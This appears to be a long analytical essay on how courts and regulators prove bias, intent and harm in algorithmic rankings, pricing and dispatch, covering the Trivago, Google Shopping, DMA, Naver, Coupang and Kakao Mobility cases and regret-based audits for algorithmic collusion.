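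Trivago also argued that Bajanov's predictive model was irrelevant because it analysed the program's outcomes, not the program. The judges replied that Trivago had given no cogent reason why a court could not infer how an algorithm operates from its outcomes. Future claimants will probably find this the most useful part of the ruling. The inference was unusually safe here, though, because Parkes accepted that when the green offer was not the cheapest, the fee best explained why it had won.

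The court trusted black-box methods somewhat less than the lawyer Peter Leonard suggested in SCL's *The Deceptive Algorithm in Court* (2020). He called the case novel, partly because he thought the judge had relied on the results of test queries and not on a deconstruction of the algorithm. But the main figures came from Trivago's own records of past listings, and Parkes had analysed the program itself, with its real weights.

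### Did higher fees mean better offers?

In Trivago's defence, its economist Mr Smith theorised that a high fee signals a good offer. A booking site earns nothing from a click unless the visitor books. A site with an attractive offer should turn more clicks into bookings, so it can afford to bid more for each click. On this theory, the program favoured good offers by favouring high fees, without assessing the offers directly.

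Mr Smith had offered no data, but Parkes collected some. On three days in July and August 2019, he searched Trivago's website and found 85 listings in which the green offer was at least 1% more expensive than the cheapest one displayed. For each pair of offers, he recorded the bed size and whether the offer included free cancellation, free Wi-Fi, free breakfast and payment at the hotel. The offers differed in more than price in 87% of pairs, and where the differences were statistically significant, they favoured the green offer. The program did not use any of these features, so Parkes concluded that the fee must be conveying them.

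The judge was not persuaded. Nobody at the trial knew how booking sites decided what to bid. Parkes had not put a value on the features, so there was no way to tell whether a free breakfast was worth the higher price. His comparison also left out the offers that Trivago had hidden because their fees were too low.

Mr Smith's own report suggests another reason for doubt, since he listed the profit on each booking among the things that affect a bid. Suppose one booking site turns 10% of clicks into bookings and earns €10 on each, so that a click is worth €1 to it. A second site turns 5% of clicks into bookings but earns €30 on each, so a click is worth €1.50. The second site can outbid the first even though visitors are less keen on its offers.

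The appeal judges dismissed the whole argument as "at best another distraction". That seems a little harsh on Parkes, whose pattern was real and needed explaining. But to show that quality explained it, Trivago would have needed evidence from the booking sites about how they set their bids.

A related argument failed because none of Trivago's officers or employees testified. The priority modifier depended heavily on the landing page score, which Trivago had told booking sites and the regulator measured how good a booking site's web page was for users. Neither expert had been able to analyse how Trivago calculated the score, and Parkes acknowledged that his conclusions about it were "contingent" on Trivago's statements being true. Since nobody with personal knowledge had confirmed those statements, the judge refused to assume that the score worked as described. He added that a good web page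 is not the same as a good hotel offer.

### Silence, inference and penalty

The appeal judges in the Federal Court of Australia said that the trial judge had not in effect made Trivago prove its innocence. The regulator had the burden of proof throughout and met it with expert evidence that none of the program's inputs had any apparent relevance to the quality of the room offer. Trivago then chose to argue that the fee was a sign of quality, and the trial judge did not accept its evidence.

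The judges remarked that the operation of the algorithm was "peculiarly within the knowledge of Trivago", and that the company had not given even its own expert everything he needed to analyse it fully. Trivago's silence mattered because it left the regulator's evidence largely unanswered. The judges didn't treat the silence itself as proof of the regulator's case, as they might have done by drawing an adverse inference (a conclusion against a party that withholds evidence).

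Above many green offers, Trivago's website also showed a higher price in red. Visitors would naturally assume that both prices were for the same category of room, but Trivago's own pop-up text warned that the room or amenities behind the red price might be different. The trial judge inferred from this warning that they sometimes were. Trivago also complained that this inference went too far, because the regulator had never proved that the pop-up text was true.

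Under Australian law, a court without direct proof needs circumstances that support "a reasonable and definite inference". Choosing between two equally probable explanations is guesswork and does not meet this test. The appeal judges held that the inference about the red price did meet it, partly because Trivago had admitted the same thing about an earlier version of the display.

The regulator alleged that Trivago led visitors to expect an impartial price comparison throughout the period, but the trial judge found this proved only up to 2 July 2018. There was no evidence of television advertising after that date, and the display alone did not convey the whole message. The allegation failed for the later period because it depended on what Trivago had told people, which the ranking data could not establish.

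The courts also relied little on those data when they came closest to a finding about Trivago's intentions. Trivago's website mentioned "compensation" from booking sites without making clear who received it or how much it affected the ranking. The appeal judges found it difficult to escape the conclusion that Trivago had chosen unclear language to avoid telling consumers how important the fee was.

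The Federal Court later ordered Trivago to pay A$44.7 million in penalties. According to the ACCC, the regulator that brought the case, Trivago admitted that it had received about A$58 million in fees from clicks on offers that were not the cheapest, and that consumers had overpaid booking sites by about A$38 million as a result.

### Auditing prices by regret

The experts could compare Trivago's choices with a promise it had made, but a seller that sets its prices by algorithm has usually promised nothing about them. Such algorithms might learn to keep prices above the competitive level without anybody agreeing to it. US courts generally require an express agreement before they treat high prices as illegal collusion, and there is no such agreement when two algorithms have merely learned to avoid undercutting each other.

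Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose a test that uses the records a pricing algorithm keeps while in use. They prefer these records to source code, which reveals little about how a neural network behaves, and to simulations, which can't cover every situation the algorithm will meet. The test measures the seller's regret, meaning how much more it could have earned with other prices, given what its rivals charged and what buyers wanted.

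In one example, two sellers offer competing products that cost them 10 and 20 cents. Each buyer values each product at some amount between nothing and a dollar, with every amount equally likely. The sellers charge about 50 and 55 cents if they compete, but might charge 60 and 66 if they collude.

At 60 cents, the first seller earns an average of about 17.1 cents per visiting buyer, more than the roughly 16 cents it would earn if both sellers competed. But while its rival stays at 66, it could earn about 17.7 cents by cutting its price to 52. The difference of 0.6 cents is its regret. A seller pursuing only its own profit from each sale would have cut the price, so persistent regret suggests that something else is keeping the price high.

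The simplest version of regret compares the seller's earnings with what the best single price would have earned, but sellers can get around it. Suppose the first seller can recognise buyers who value neither product above 50 cents. It charges them 30 cents and charges everyone else 66 cents, the same as its rival. No single price would have earned it more, so it passes. Hartline and colleagues therefore use a stricter measure called calibrated regret. Under this measure, a seller fails if it could have earned more by replacing one of its prices with another every time it used that price. This seller would have earned more by replacing 66 cents with 60, so it fails.

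*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) shows that the simple version can fail even when neither seller has private information. One seller can manipulate a common kind of learning algorithm so that both sellers charge above-competitive prices and still pass.

An auditor also needs to know what would have happened at prices the seller did not charge. The refined audit deals with this in four steps.

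1. The auditor estimates sales at each price the algorithm might have charged. The records contain the price, the quantity sold and the probability with which the algorithm picked that price. If it picked 50 cents with a probability of 1%, each sale at 50 cents counts as a hundred, to stand in for the times it picked something else.
2. For prices that the algorithm had no chance of picking, the auditor assumes whatever would make the seller look worst. Buyers do not buy more when the price goes up, so sales at such a price can be no higher than at the next lower price the algorithm might have picked. The auditor assumes that they are equally high. If there is no lower price to go by, the auditor assumes that everybody would have bought.
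3. The auditor rarely knows the seller's true costs, so she calculates the regret for every cost that the regulator considers plausible and keeps the lowest result.
4. She adds a margin for sampling error and fails the seller if the total is above a set threshold.

The pessimistic assumption effectively puts the burden of proof on the seller, whereas in the Trivago case the regulator carried it. A seller with competitive prices but poor records can fail. Hartline and colleagues accept this because they think the seller should have to show that it is competing. The earlier paper argues that any good algorithm can be adapted to keep the necessary records at little cost. If so, the burden seems fair for a large online retailer, but perhaps less fair for a small shop that rents its pricing software.

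The audit assumes that the seller's costs stay constant and that it keeps honest records. It also needs a lot of data. Suppose a seller chooses among ten prices of up to a dollar, giving each at least a 5% chance in every round. With a target regret of one cent, the formula in the 2025 paper guarantees a reliable result, at 95% confidence, only after about 7 billion rounds. Fewer may well be enough in practice, but Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that the method suits online markets with very frequent sales.

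### What regret cannot show about purpose

A seller can fail the audit because its algorithm is bad at maximising profit. Hartline and colleagues concede that such a seller may not be colluding. They argue that regulators can reasonably fail it anyway, because algorithms that would pass are readily available. That argument might justify a rule that every pricing algorithm must pass the audit, but it wouldn't justify a finding that a particular seller meant to collude.

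A seller can also pass the audit while charging too much. In the 2025 paper, Hartline and colleagues simulated two sellers that used a standard learning algorithm and had the costs from the earlier example. The algorithms usually settled on prices of 60 and 65 cents, well above the competitive level. With the first seller's true cost of 10 cents, the audit's estimate of its regret was about 1.2 cents. But if the regulator could not rule out a cost of 30 cents, the estimate fell to about 0.3 cents, and the seller would pass at a threshold of 0.6. The seller could pass without lying about its costs because the algorithm had settled on prices that would have been competitive for a firm with higher costs.

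For this reason, Hartline and colleagues suggest combining two approaches from US antitrust law. Failing the audit would be illegal without further inquiry into its effects (a "per se" rule). The regulator would still have to investigate the market to decide which costs are plausible, much as courts do when they judge whether a business practice is reasonable.

Hartline and colleagues also imagine a seller who secretly flips a coin to choose between a collusive algorithm and a competitive one. If the coin selects the competitive algorithm, the seller passes the audit, and they would not penalise the seller even if the auditor found out about the coin. They prove that nobody can reliably work out from the records of a single run how an algorithm would have behaved had chance gone differently. A court concerned with purpose would probably want to know about the coin, and would need documents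 or witnesses to find out.

The audit compares behaviour with a goal the auditor has chosen in advance, here the seller's own profit, though in principle she could choose another. The price comparisons in the Trivago case roughly measured regret against the company's promise, since they showed how often, and by how much, the website could have done better for travellers. The experts had to look at the fees to learn what the website was pursuing instead, because the price comparisons could not show this.

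### Applying these methods to AI models

Both methods depend on conditions that a large AI model may not meet, including stability. All three of Trivago's dates fell before May 2018, but the judge applied the experts' findings to conduct as late as September 2019. That is reasonable only if the ranking rule stayed much the same. The regret audit allows an algorithm to change its prices as it learns, but the seller's costs must stay constant, and a pass covers only the period in the records. Developers update AI models frequently, and a company can change a model's behaviour overnight by rewriting its instructions.

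The analyst also needs to know the inputs. The experts listed ten for Trivago's program, and the regulator's case relied heavily on room quality not being among them. A similar argument about a language model would be much harder to make, because a model's behaviour can reflect anything in the text it receives or learned from. That text may well include the name and products of the company that built the model, and an investigator could hardly prove that this information played no part by pointing to its absence from a list.

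Finally, the program must choose from a manageable set of options. Trivago's program chose among the offers for one hotel, and the sellers in the pricing examples chose from a fixed list of prices, so an analyst could consider every alternative. The regret audit needs an amount of data that grows at least with the square of the number of options. With a thousand prices instead of ten, it would need more than 20,000 times as many rounds. A model that answers in free text has more possible answers than anyone could list, and usually no record exists of what would have followed from the answers it didn't give.

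Some uses of AI models come much closer to meeting these conditions. Suppose a travel company uses a model to pick one of ten hotel offers. An investigator could record the prices and commissions, raise the commission on an offer the model rejected, and run the model again to see whether it now picks that offer. After enough runs, she could say with some confidence how much commission affects that model's choice of hotel under those instructions. She would know much less about what the same model tends to choose when asked to plan the whole trip.

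## Search rankings and their effects on rivals

The regulator in the Trivago case had proved enough once it showed how the program chose offers, because Trivago had told visitors something different. A competition authority usually has to prove more. It typically accuses a platform of self-preferencing, which means favouring its own or its affiliates' products over those of rivals on the same platform. The platform may have promised nothing about its ranking, so the authority has to show how the ranking affected competition. Most of that evidence comes from outside the program, such as search positions, clicks, visits and sales.

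### Before and after an algorithm change

An authority normally looks first for a date when the platform changed its ranking program. If rivals' positions drop sharply that week and nothing else changed, the change is the obvious explanation. The authority can then use click data to work out how many visitors the rivals lost because of their lower positions. It can also follow the rivals for months or years to see whether they recover, find customers elsewhere or close.

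The longer a study tracks rivals' traffic after a ranking change, the more other explanations there are for a drop. Suppose a comparison site had 1,000 visits a day before the change and has 600 a year later. In a neighbouring country, where the platform kept its old ranking program, similar sites fell from 1,000 visits to 850, perhaps because shoppers had started going straight to Amazon. The change then probably caused about 250 of the first site's 400 lost daily visits. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that visits in the two countries would otherwise have moved together, which nobody can check directly.

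How much lost visits reduce competition also depends on how heavily a rival relies on the platform. A site that gets a tenth of its visitors from the platform can lose half of them and carry on much as before, while a site that gets nine-tenths of its visitors that way may not survive the same loss.

### Google Shopping

In June 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own comparison shopping service, which collects offers for a product from many online shops. Google's first such service, a separate site called Froogle, did so badly that Google staff wrote in 2006 that it "simply doesn't work". In 2008 Google began showing its own product results in Europe, with pictures and prices, in boxes at or near the top of its general search page.

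Rival comparison sites stayed among the ordinary results, where Google's ranking programs tended to demote them. One of these programs, Panda, demoted pages with little original content. It was likely to demote comparison sites because they consist largely of other companies' offers. Google did not apply Panda or the rest of its ordinary ranking to its own boxes. The Commission found that even the highest-ranked rival appeared, on average, only on the fourth page of results.

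The Commission used click data to show that this mattered. The ten ordinary results on the first page together got about 95% of clicks on ordinary results, and the first result on the second page got about 1%. The Commission also had evidence that position affected clicks independently of relevance, because moving the same result from first to third place cut its clicks by about half.

Visits to Google's service grew 45-fold in the United Kingdom and 35-fold in Germany after the conduct began. Traffic to some rivals suddenly fell by 85% in the United Kingdom and by up to 92% in Germany. These worst cases are poor evidence of what happened to the typical rival, so the Commission also examined traffic trends across a much larger group of comparison sites.

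Google argued instead that Panda and the boxes made search better for users. Ruling on Google's challenge in November 2021, the General Court accepted that both might be improvements in themselves, but found that this did not justify exempting Google's own service from the treatment its rivals received.

Google also argued that its boxes had not caused the rivals' decline. It compared countries with and without the boxes, and it ran an experiment that hid the boxes from some users. Google said neither analysis showed that the boxes took much traffic from rivals. The General Court was not persuaded, because both analyses left the demotions in place, and a rival on the fourth page gains very little when a box disappears from the first. The Commission had objected to the combination of prominent boxes and demoted rivals, so a useful comparison had to remove both.

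The Commission had to show at least potential effects, but did not have to prove that any rival had closed. The court thought it had shown such effects for comparison shopping, because comparison sites got a large share of their visitors from Google, searchers rarely looked beyond the first few results, and the sites could not effectively replace the visitors they lost. The Commission had also claimed that the conduct could harm competition in general search, but the court found its reasons too vague and annulled that finding, while leaving the whole fine in place. Potential effects are therefore easier to prove than actual ones, but an authority still has to explain how they would occur.

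Google appealed again in January 2022, according to Reuters' *Google launches fresh appeal to overturn $2.8 billion fine* (2022). The Court of Justice dismissed the appeal in September 2024. It said that a dominant company does not necessarily break the law by favoring its own products over competitors', but that Google had broken it because of the market's particular features and the way Google had discriminated. The Commission had to prove that the conduct caused the effects, but did not always have to reconstruct what would have happened without that conduct.

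The court has since gone a little further in the Commission's favour. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Google Android* (2026) announced that in July 2026 the court upheld a fine of about €4.1 billion for conditions Google had attached to its Android phone software, including pre-installation of its apps. Google had argued that people used its apps because they were better, and that an equally good rival could have matched them. The court held that the Commission did not have to test whether an equally efficient rival could have competed. Google had also raised the question of whether its free licensing model would have survived without those conditions. Skadden's *Google Android, the Final Chapter* (2026) adds that this question was relevant only as a possible justification. Google had to prove that justification, and the General Court had already found its evidence insufficient.

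Rivals who want compensation have to prove more than potential effects, because a court can award damages only for a loss. They may also have to prove when the abuse stopped. Google told a tribunal in June 2026 that its changes after the 2017 decision had ended the abuse (Janes, 2026, *Google Says Shopping Search Remedy Ended Antitrust Abuse*). A Stockholm court had reached the opposite conclusion in Klarna Technologies' damages case, which cost Google about £950 million (PPC Land, *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services*).

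### The Digital Markets Act

The Google Shopping dispute lasted more than a decade, and much of it was about the effects of Google's conduct. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) now removes the need to prove such effects for gatekeepers, the large platforms that the Commission designates under the act. Under Article 6(5), a gatekeeper may not favour its own services over similar ones from other companies in ranking, or in the crawling and indexing that feed into it.

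In *Case DMA.100193* (2026), the European Commission decided on 23 July 2026 that Google had broken this rule since March 2024. The case covers Google's services for shopping, flights, trains, lodging, local places, translation, sports results and games. According to PPC Land, the Commission's test is whether Google offers a service that is separate from its search engine and appears with the search results, whether other companies offer similar services that Google also ranks, and whether Google treats its own service more favourably.

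The Commission can largely prove favourable treatment by describing the results page. It compares how often each service appears, how much information and how many pictures are shown for each, and what users can do without leaving the page. Google's product boxes, for example, lead to a preview page with prices, ratings and shipping costs, and to a dedicated tab that no individual rival has.

Google objected that the Commission had produced no evidence of harm to rivals, suppliers or users. The Commission replied that it did not need any, because the DMA applies whatever the effect on competition in a particular market. The act also requires gatekeepers to demonstrate that their compliance measures work. The Commission therefore does not need traffic trends, a comparison country or an explanation of why a rival declined. It also does not need to prove that Google meant to harm anyone, although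 it found when setting the fine that Google "could not have been unaware" of the breach.

Much of the argument is therefore about what counts as a separate service. Google says that a search engine may present its results in any format, so a box of hotels with prices is a search result. The Commission considers the box a separate service if users can filter and compare offers in order to buy. The solitaire game that appears when somebody searches for one is more clearly a separate service, since Google writes the game itself rather than finding it on a website.

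The requirement to prove effects had protected companies from fines for designs that harmed nobody. The DMA removes that protection, presumably because legislators thought that gatekeepers would usually do harm by favouring their own services and that proving the harm case by case took too long. A finding under Article 6(5) therefore establishes less than the Google Shopping judgments did. It shows that Google gave its own services better placement, but not whether any rival lost business as a result.

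The Commission fined Google €460 million for the search breach and gave it 60 days to comply (European Commission, *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). The rest of the €890 million concerned Google's app store. Google said the same day that it was considering an appeal (PPC Land, *Google weighs appeal says 890 million euro EU fine kills search*, 2026). In September it announced changes to European search that its senior vice-president Nick Fox said "degrade the user experience for Europeans" (The Next Web, *Google made search worse in Europe, and said so out loud*). Specialised search sites such as Expedia may become more prominent, but Google's algorithm will still set the order (Engadget, *Google will 'degrade' Search in Europe to avoid EU fines*). The Commission will therefore still have to check whether that order is fair.

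It has not yet settled how the rule applies to AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries Google shows with its results, or to AI Mode, its more conversational form of search. But in June 2026 the United Kingdom's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) required Google to rank ordinary results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including in AI search features, according to the CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026). Such a rule will be harder to enforce against a written answer than against a list. If an AI summary recommends a single hotel, the other hotels have no position to compare, and the wording may change each time somebody asks.

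### Naver Shopping

The Korea Fair Trade Commission (KFTC) modelled its case against Naver on the Google Shopping theory, but the Korean Supreme Court rejected the resulting decision. Naver, Korea's leading search company, runs a comparison shopping service and a marketplace called Smart Store, where independent sellers open online shops. The KFTC found that between about February 2012 and August 2020, Naver repeatedly changed the comparison service's ranking program to favour Smart Store sellers over those on rival marketplaces. According to the KFTC, one change multiplied the scores of products on rival marketplaces by a number below one. The KFTC fined Naver 26.6 billion won.

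The KFTC argued in a note published as the OECD's *Algorithmic competition* (2023) that Naver secretly manipulated its ranking and that, "as a result", its share of the marketplace business increased significantly. By the KFTC's figures, that share rose from about 5% in March 2015 to about 21% in March 2018.

A rise like that could have more than one cause. Suppose that total marketplace sales doubled in the same three years, from 100 to 200. Naver's sales would have grown from 5 to 42, and its rivals' from 95 to 158. The rivals would have lost share while selling two-thirds more. Naver might have overtaken them by biasing the ranking in its own favor, by charging sellers less and making payment easier, or by some combination of these.

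On 16 October 2025, South Korea's Supreme Court held that dominance alone does not oblige a platform to treat other companies' products the same as its own. The Korea Fair Trade Commission (KFTC) had to show a specific concern about effects such as higher prices, lower output, less innovation or fewer effective competitors, not just disadvantage to particular rivals.

The KFTC also had to show this in the right market. Naver was dominant in comparison shopping, but the alleged harm was to competition among marketplaces. According to IFLR, the court noted that Naver's comparison service was only a limited route to the marketplaces, rival marketplaces kept growing and promising new ones had entered. The High Court should have examined whether Naver grew because of the ranking changes, because it competed well or because the whole market was expanding.

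On intention, the Supreme Court objected that the KFTC had picked five changes out of dozens that Naver had made over the years. This is a reasonable objection, because if a company makes 50 neutral changes and half of them happen to help its own sellers, anyone can pick five that look like a campaign. The objection is weaker against a change that treats products differently because of the marketplace they come from, since such a change is unlikely to favour Naver by accident, however many others Naver made. Even then, the change would not show whether Naver wanted to restrict competition or merely to sell more.

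The European and Korean courts disagree less than the results suggest. Neither recognises a general duty of equal treatment or requires proof that a rival has closed. The biggest difference may be in the facts. The Commission showed that comparison sites depended on Google for visitors they could not replace, whereas the KFTC showed nothing comparable for marketplaces and Naver. Wolters Kluwer's review of the year makes a similar argument, describing Google as almost "superdominant" in European search and Naver as still facing competitive pressure.

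### When a tilted ranking deceives users

The KFTC had also accused Naver of deceiving shoppers. This claim did not require proof of dominance, but it failed too. Naver had told shoppers which factors its default ranking used, and it let them sort by price or number of reviews. The Supreme Court thought that an average consumer would not rely on the default order alone to decide which product was better.

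The court said that a company may design a ranking around its own value judgments and business strategy, and need not disclose them to the public. The ranking becomes unlawful if it is deceptive and may interfere with consumers' rational choices. Under this rule, an undisclosed goal is not in itself deceptive, and the claimant must show that it led users to believe something false. EU law, by contrast, requires sites that rank traders' products to disclose the main parameters of the ranking.

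Three weeks later, on 6 November 2025, the same court applied this reasoning to Naver's video search. The KFTC had found that Naver overhauled the program in August 2017, told only its own video service how it worked, and gave extra weight to videos in one section of that service. It fined Naver 300 million won. The High Court cancelled the fine. It agreed with the KFTC that the extra weight deceived customers, but held that not telling competitors about the changes did not.

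The Supreme Court disagreed about the weight as well. Digital Today reported that the favoured videos had passed an additional internal review, so promoting them might have benefited viewers. The law also required proof that viewers were led to think these videos were significantly better than competitors', and the KFTC had none. Naver argued that people choose a video by its title, thumbnail and content more than by its rank.

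Click data like that used against Google would probably not have filled this gap. Such data can show that people click a video more often when it is at the top, but someone may click the first video because it is nearest, without believing it is better than the fifth. To prove that people believed higher-ranked videos were better, the KFTC could have shown two groups of viewers the same videos in different orders and asked each group how good they expected the videos to be.

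### Criticism of the rulings

Korean politicians and the KFTC reacted angrily to the Supreme Court's Naver ruling. At a seminar they held in parliament on 18 November 2025, ruling-party lawmakers called for new legislation, saying that existing competition law could not deal with self-preferencing (Lee and Lee, 2025, *South Korean lawmakers rally behind platform bills after Supreme Court's Naver ruling*). In-hye Ko, the KFTC director for platform policy, reportedly accused the court of "moving backwards from years of policy discussions about platform market power".

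Yong Lim, of Seoul National University, defended the ruling. He argued that courts must assess the evidence in each case and should not condemn a dominant platform merely because it operates in several markets. He did not think the ruling necessarily favoured platforms or would block the KFTC from enforcing the law.

Lim's reading seems closer to what the court decided. The KFTC lost because it had not proved the effects on marketplaces, and it might win the next case with better evidence. But the critics have a practical point, because the platform holds most of the data needed to tell a biased ranking from good service, and the market may have changed permanently by the time an authority does so. That is an argument for legislators to pass a law like the DMA.

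The shopping case resumed at the Seoul High Court on 30 April 2026 (Lee, 2026, *Naver self-preferencing case resumes in South Korea after Supreme Court remand*). The High Court has to apply the Supreme Court's view of the law, so the KFTC will need to link the ranking changes to harm among marketplaces much more convincingly than it did the first time. In the video case, the Supreme Court told the High Court to rule for Naver on every claim.

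### Coupang and the two Korean standards

Coupang, a large Korean online retailer, sells its own stock and own-brand goods alongside products from independent sellers. The KFTC accuses it of manipulating its search rankings to favour the goods it sells itself, and of having employees write reviews of its own-brand products. The KFTC fined Coupang 162.8 billion won for deceiving customers, more than six times the Naver Shopping fine. It also referred the case to prosecutors, who indicted Coupang over the rankings on 1 May 2025.

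The fine and the indictment are based on the same article of the fair-trade act but require different proof. The Supreme Court explained the difference in 2018 in a case about the company KNN Life. In a criminal case about an unfair trade practice, the unfairness of the conduct is part of what the defendant must have intended. The KFTC can in principle impose a fine or an order without proving that intent, if the company had no justification.

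Suppose Coupang's managers knew they were moving own-brand goods up the page, but saw this as similar to a supermarket putting its own cereal at eye level. The KFTC could still win if shoppers were likely to take the ranking for a neutral measure of quality, because the managers' honest view would not make the ranking less misleading. The prosecutors would have a much harder case, because they would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the managers intended to do something unfair. Showing that the managers knew how the program worked would probably not be enough.

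The acquittals over the price promise that Yogiyo demanded from restaurants show how evidence about effects can bear on intent. The appeal court thought that the promise might have benefited consumers and that it helped to sustain a pricing plan that suited small restaurants. Such evidence makes it harder to conclude that managers meant to treat anyone unfairly, even if the regulator was entitled to object. Wolters Kluwer's review argues that the Coupang indictment goes too far and warns that criminal liability for ordinary commercial conduct could discourage competition. It makes an exception for fraud and other independently wrongful conduct, and the prosecutors would say they have found roughly that.

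Coupang's appeal against the fine was still under way in June 2026, when Coupang and the KFTC disagreed in court about what the Naver Shopping ruling meant for the case. Lee (2026), in *Coupang, KFTC clash over ranking algorithms in latest appeal hearing*, described the question as whether a ranking should reflect a platform's business judgment or a product's objective quality. Coupang can rely on the Supreme Court's statement that a platform may rank by its own strategy and keep the details to itself. The KFTC's best response is probably to point to the reviews. Shoppers are likely to take a high rating as evidence of what customers thought, so the reviews are much closer to a false statement than a high place in a list is.

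The indictment remains an accusation. As in the Yogiyo case, an acquittal would not contradict the KFTC's fine.

### Favouritism, purpose and harm

These cases involve three findings that people often confuse: that a ranking favoured the platform, that the platform intended this, and that it harmed competition or consumers. The first is usually the easiest to prove. An authority can establish it from the results page, as the Commission did under the DMA, or from the positions of rival products before and after a change.

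A company can intend to favour its own service in search rankings without intending to harm competition. Naver studied how its changes would affect what users saw, so it may well have known that some of them would help Smart Store. A regulator who proves that Naver wanted more sales for Smart Store must still prove that it wanted to weaken competition among marketplaces, if the statute requires that purpose. In the Google Shopping case, the Commission didn't have to prove either purpose.

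Harm is a separate question, and harm to rivals may not be the same as harm to consumers. A comparison site can lose most of its visitors because the platform has built something better, and misleading reviews can lead shoppers to buy worse products while every rival retailer prospers. An authority that has measured only rivals' traffic has therefore not shown that consumers lost anything, although the law may allow it to act before consumers are harmed.

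Purpose is still harder to establish when a ranking program is trained on clicks. Suppose a shop's managers boost their own-brand kettle, which puts it first and an equally good rival third. Out of every 100 shoppers, 20 click the own-brand kettle and 10 click the rival, a difference due only to position. The managers then remove the boost and train a new ranking program on those clicks. Unless the engineers correct for position, the program will rate the own-brand kettle as twice as appealing and keep it first.

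As in the hotel example, the new code would look neutral. An investigator could still prove the favouritism by swapping the positions of the two kettles for some shoppers and counting the clicks again. To prove that anyone intended it, she would have to find the records of the old boost and show that somebody knew what the new program would learn from it.

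## Ride-hailing dispatch, pay and neutral-looking rules

A company can favour its affiliates without naming them in its code by using a proxy criterion, a rule that looks neutral but closely tracks another characteristic, such as affiliation with the platform. In the case against the South Korean taxi app Kakao Mobility, the rule concerned how often drivers accept calls. The two sides disagree about whether the company adopted it to serve passengers faster or to help its own franchise.

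### The KFTC's findings on Kakao Mobility

Kakao Mobility's app, Kakao T, handles more than 90% of app-based taxi hailing in Korea. Any taxi driver can use it to get ordinary calls, for which passengers pay no booking fee. Since March 2019 Kakao Mobility has also run a taxi franchise, Kakao T Blue. Franchise drivers take ordinary calls as well as Blue calls, which cost the passenger up to 3,000 won extra. The case concerns only ordinary calls, for which franchise and independent drivers compete.

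In February 2023 the KFTC announced that the company had secretly favoured affiliated drivers through three rules, which Lee describes in *Kakao Mobility's 'Secret Preferential Treatment'*. From 20 March 2019 to mid-April 2020, the app gave a call to an affiliated driver who could reach the passenger within a set time, even when an independent driver was nearer. In mid-April 2020 the company began to rely heavily on acceptance rates, the share of offered calls a driver accepts, and gave drivers above a threshold of 40% or 50% the first chance at a call. The KFTC also found that the app gave affiliated drivers few or no low-paying trips of under a kilometre.

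The two groups were very unlikely to have similar acceptance rates. The app assigned calls to affiliated drivers automatically, without showing them the destination, while independent drivers saw the destination and had five seconds to decide whether to accept.

Lee's *'Secret Preferential Treatment for Own Employees' at Kakao Mobility* reports that the KFTC relied on what the company's staff knew and wrote as evidence of purpose. Staff had checked in advance how the acceptance-rate rule would divide the work, and found that about 73% of dispatches went to affiliated drivers and 27% to independents. Employees wrote in a work chat that "the KFTC will catch us" if it became known that they gave franchise drivers priority. The KFTC's examiner added that if the company had only wanted a better service, it should have told drivers about the change.

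The advance check shows that the company expected a disparity, but it doesn't show that the company wanted one. The 73% is also hard to interpret without knowing what share of the available drivers were affiliated and how many rides they already got. The chat message is more damaging because it describes giving franchise drivers priority because they are franchise drivers. Even so, employees who fear the regulator may just think it would misunderstand them.

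The KFTC also had figures on effects, set out in a note published as the OECD's *Monopolisation, Moat Building and Entrenchment Strategies* (2024). Between May 2019 and July 2021, affiliated drivers completed 35 to 321 more rides a month than independents and earned 1.04 to 2.21 times as much. The KFTC argued that the higher income drew drivers into the franchise. The franchise grew from 1,507 taxis at the end of 2019 to 36,253 two years later, and its share of all franchise taxis rose from 14.2% to 73.7%.

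The KFTC provisionally set the fine at 25.7 billion won and later raised it to 27.1 billion. It also ordered Kakao Mobility to remove discriminatory elements from the dispatch program and to calculate acceptance rates fairly.

### Kakao Mobility's defence

The company replied that it had used acceptance rates since 2017, two years before it had any franchise taxis to favour. It said some drivers looked at the destination and turned down unprofitable trips, so if the app kept offering calls to the nearest driver, passengers would wait while one driver after another refused.

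Choi's *Kakao Mobility Faces 'Heavy Fine' Blow, Takes Strong Administrative Lawsuit Stance* reports that Kakao Mobility said the April 2020 change raised the share of calls matched with a taxi by nine percentage points, and that the average time to find a driver fell from 15 seconds to 8. The company described the other two rules as temporary tests on all taxis, affiliated or not, and complained that the KFTC had singled out the few rules that looked bad among many.

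The KFTC thought the company had measured the wrong waiting time. Passengers learned sooner that a taxi was coming, but it often came from farther away, so they waited longer for it to arrive.

Kakao Mobility could also cite a review by a committee of outside experts that it had set up. The committee examined the source code and 1.7 billion calls from a six-month period, and made unannounced inspections to confirm that the servers were running the same code. In 2022 it reported that it had found no logic that discriminated by affiliation or trip length, according to Kang's *Kakao T Announces No Discrimination Based on Franchise Status or Distance*. The committee attributed independent drivers' lower acceptance rates to their freedom to choose.

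The committee and the KFTC could both be right. According to the KFTC, the explicit priority for affiliated drivers ended in April 2020, long before the committee's review. The acceptance-rate rule was still in place, but a program can sort drivers by acceptance rate without referring to affiliation.

### How a proxy criterion works

An invented example shows why such code can look neutral and still favour one group. Suppose 100 free taxis are scattered at random around a passenger, half of them affiliated and half independent. Affiliated drivers accept 80% of calls because acceptance is automatic (the rest fail because, for example, the driver cancels). Independent drivers accept 20%. So 40 affiliated drivers and 10 independents would take this call.

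One possible rule offers the call to the nearest driver, then to the next nearest, until somebody accepts. The passenger gets the nearest of the 50 willing drivers. That driver will be affiliated 80% of the time, even though the rule ignores both affiliation and acceptance rates.

The engineers now give priority to drivers who accept at least half of their calls. The app offers each call to affiliated drivers first, and independents get almost no calls.

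| | Nearest driver first | High acceptance rates first |
|---|---|---|
| Rides that go to affiliated drivers | 80% | Nearly all |
| Average time lost, at 5 seconds per refusal | About 5 seconds | About 1 second |
| Average drive to the passenger | 5 minutes (assumed) | About 5 minutes 35 seconds |
| Passengers without a taxi, if the app gives up after three refusals | About 12% | Under 1% |

The drive is longer because the app now looks for the nearest of 40 willing taxis instead of 50. With fewer taxis in the same area, the nearest is about 12% farther away on average.

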